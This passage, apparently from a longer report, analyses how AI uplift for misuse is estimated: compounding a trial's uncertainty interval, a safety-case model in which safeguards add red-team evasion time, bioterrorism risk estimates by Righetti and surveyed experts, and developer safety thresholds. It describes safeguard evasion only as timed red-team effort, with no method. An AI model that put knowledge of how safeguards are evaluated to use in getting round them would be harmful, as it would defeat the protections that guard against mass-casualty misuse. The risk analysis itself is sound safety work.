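The trial tested mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Participants got access to two newer models only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, because models, supporting tools and users' skill will all improve.

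### Multiplying the trial's interval

Applying the estimate for one task to every step of a longer process compounds its uncertainty. In a hypothetical five-step process where the same unknown multiplier, between 0.74 and 2.62, applies to every step, the total multiplier ranges from 0.74⁵ to 2.62⁵, or about 0.22 to 123.

If the five multipliers are independent, their errors partly cancel. The interval's midpoint on a log scale is 1.39, and its ends are a factor of 1.88 above and below that. Multiplying the five together gives a midpoint of 1.39⁵ = 5.2. By the root-sum-of-squares rule, the ends of the combined range are a factor of exp(√5 × ln 1.88) = 4.1 above and below this midpoint, or about 1.3 to 22.

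| | One shared multiplier | Five independent multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Median total uplift | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Mean total uplift | 19 | 6.8 |
| 95% range | 0.22 to 123 | 1.3 to 22 |
| Chance that AI lowers success | 15% | 1% |

Assuming independence makes an inconclusive result look conclusive. The interval for one task includes values below 1, but the range for five tasks assumed to be independent does not, because the calculation counts the same 153 participants as five separate pieces of evidence.

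Neither range is a forecast. The interval for a typical task combines uncertainty about the average effect, which all tasks share, with differences specific to each task, so the right assumption about dependence is somewhere between the two columns. Both ranges also ignore the fact that a probability can't exceed 1. On one task, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so help could have multiplied that rate by at most about 1.8.

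The trial's own analysis is a better guide to what happens when tasks combine. The pooled model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completion of the three core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the typical-task estimate gives 2.9, which is above that interval. The 1.32 is for novices who had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, and it doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage an attack would do.

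### Uplift through saved time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define uplift as a difference. They imagine a developer who wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm once it has safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, a; the damage per success, D; the distribution of the time T that novices will spend on an attempt; and the chance of success after spending time t, written p(t). The risk is then

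R = a × D × E(p(T))

where the expectation averages the chance of success over the different times that novices invest. The model has one success curve for a world without the assistant, another for the assistant without safeguards, and a third for the assistant with them. Uplift is the risk under the third curve minus the risk under the first. (The printed formula for risk without the assistant uses the wrong curve, apparently by mistake.)

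Safeguards work by slowing attackers down. The developer pays a red team to get around them and records how long each harmful request takes. The risk model adds that time to the attempt. If a novice with an unguarded assistant could reach a given chance of success after two months, and evading the safeguards takes another two months, the novice reaches the same chance after four.

An invented example shows why attackers' patience matters. Attackers make 20 attempts a year, and each success does $50 million in damage. An attempt has a 5% chance of success if the attacker works on it for long enough, and no chance otherwise. The time needed is six months without AI, four months with the guarded assistant, and two months with the unguarded one. Half of the attackers give up after one month, 40% after three months, and 10% after a year.

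Without AI, only the most patient 10% persist long enough, and expected harm is $5 million a year. The unguarded assistant raises this to $25 million, because the middle group now persists long enough too. The safeguards bring it back to $5 million, so the uplift is zero. But if the middle group would work for five months, the uplift is $20 million despite the safeguards. If evasion also takes three and a half months instead of two, the uplift is zero again. An analyst who varied only one of these estimates could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the safeguards are adequate.

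Clymer and colleagues handle uncertainty about the parameters by asking experts for conservative values. They use Monte Carlo simulations to find out how quickly risk would rise if someone published a method for defeating all the safeguards. In their example, risk takes three months to pass the limit, longer than the one month the developer allows itself to respond. The simulations vary the dates on which attempts begin but keep the parameters fixed, and they do not give a range for the risk itself.

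The earlier objection to compounded conservatism applies here, because combining several cautious values produces a safety margin of unknown size. Uplift is also a difference between two chances of success, so a cautious estimate needs a high chance with AI and a low chance without it. An analyst who makes every input pessimistic may therefore overstate the baseline and understate the uplift. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their parameters are highly uncertain and that excessive caution could amount to "crying wolf". Putting distributions into the same formula would give a range, and analysts would not have to choose one cautious value for each parameter.

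The model also assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt requires, while the number of attempts and the damage stay fixed. If AI raised all four factors of the running example by half, a model that allowed only the chance of success to change would give an uplift of $5 million a year at the medians, instead of $41 million. The team says that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. To make this assumption conservative, the developer would have to overstate the number of attempts about eightfold, and would have to estimate the effects the model leaves out to choose that number.

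### Estimates of biological misuse

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) allows AI to change both ability and willingness. The report, written for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. For each of three populations with different levels of training, Righetti multiplies six factors: the number of people in the population, the share with the technical ability, the share who would overcome operational obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He then adds the three results.

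The hypothetical AI scenario assumes systems that greatly increase technical ability and help with planning, before anyone adds safeguards. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. They had read a draft with Righetti's figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| | Without these AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
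| Yearly chance of such an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance, median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Deaths per year, median reviewer | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The brackets give 90% ranges, and the reviewers' ranges are medians of their individual answers. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. GovAI's web summary of the report gives slightly different headline figures, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

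In Righetti's estimates, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack than the specialists who already have the ability.

Righetti's central values also show that when AI changes two factors together, the combined effect can exceed the product of the separate effects. The assumed increases in ability alone multiply the risk by 4.2, and the assumed increases in willingness alone multiply it by 1.3. Adding the two increases predicts a ratio of 4.5, and multiplying the ratios predicts 5.3, but changing both factors gives 7.0. The product is too low because willingness doubles in the two groups whose ability grows most and stays the same among the specialists, who account for most of the baseline risk. Multiplying the overall ratios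 is exact only if AI changes at least one of the factors by the same proportion in every group.

Righetti reports a similar check for science and engineering graduates. If only their technical success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year, and if only their willingness rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, the figure exceeds 100,000. Righetti warns that analysts who ignore such interactions could greatly underestimate the total risk, but concedes that the interactions will be hard to measure.

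The death figures are medians of a simulated average. If the results are roughly lognormal, ranges this wide imply means about four times as high. Using means would keep the ratio of deaths with AI to deaths without it near seven, but would raise the difference from 12,000 deaths a year to about 50,000. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and compares that with the level of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. A comparison based on expected harm should use the larger difference.

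*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a wider class of events, any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The survey did not show respondents Righetti's figures. The median expert gave a yearly risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems had several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of specialists on a troubleshooting test.

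The median forecast can rise fivefold even when the typical expert expects a smaller uplift. Suppose three experts raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.3%, and from 1% to 2%. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, but the individual ratios are 15, 1 and 2, with a median of 2. A conditional forecast can also include more than the effect of AI, because a world with such capable systems might also have better defences or more people with relevant training.

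### How thresholds express uplift

AI developers have published thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording of three developers. Google DeepMind's biological threshold refers to uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is a difference in expected harm. OpenAI's depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's depends on whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds. None of these passages contains a ratio, an amount of harm or a probability of exceeding a limit, so none requires a developer to combine uncertainties.

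According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's trials measured uplift as a ratio and found 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just short of a preset level of 2. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the data may not distinguish either figure from 2. The ratios also compare scores on written protocols rather than risk. Raising the average score from 40 to 80 may add almost no risk if a plan needs a score of 90 to work, but may add a great deal if it needs 75.

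The proposed common standard starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. Uplift is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it, added up over the different kinds of attack. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues calculate uplift with single values and leave Monte Carlo simulation for later work. Their figures rely on an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime losses, which they note has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

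For biological misuse, they consider the evidence too thin to estimate attempts or casualties, so they propose a ratio of success probabilities instead. Experts would give a range for the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine the stages. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the total ratio exceeded a preset level, such as 2. This would require estimating joint uncertainty, but it remains future work because the stage estimates do not yet exist. It is also unresolved whether experts' conditional estimates would capture the dependence between stages.

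The ratio of success probabilities equals the ratio of total risk only if AI leaves the number of attempts and the harm per success unchanged. Righetti assumes that AI increases the number of attempts, since easier attacks attract more people. A threshold based on the probability of success alone would miss that part of the uplift.

In a chain of necessary steps, doubling any step's probability doubles the chance of completing the chain, however unlikely the other steps are. Anterola and colleagues would count only uplift at the stages that currently stop most attackers, because large gains at easier, informational stages may hardly affect risk while the hard stages remain very unlikely to succeed. Their argument holds for the absolute increase in risk but not for the proportional increase. A better reason to concentrate on the hard stages is that a probability cannot exceed 1, so a step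 that already succeeds 90% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.11.

The 90th-percentile rule also makes weak evidence more likely to trigger the threshold. If the interval that Hong and colleagues found for a typical task is roughly lognormal, its 90th percentile is about 2.1, which is above 2 even though their main comparison found no benefit. A larger trial with the same midpoint and an interval half as wide on the log scale would give 1.7, and the threshold would not apply. This rule is defensible as a precaution, and it gives developers a reason to run larger trials. But the proposal also requires statistically significant uplift at the hard stages, so a small trial's imprecision could cause it to meet the 90th-percentile condition but not the significance condition.
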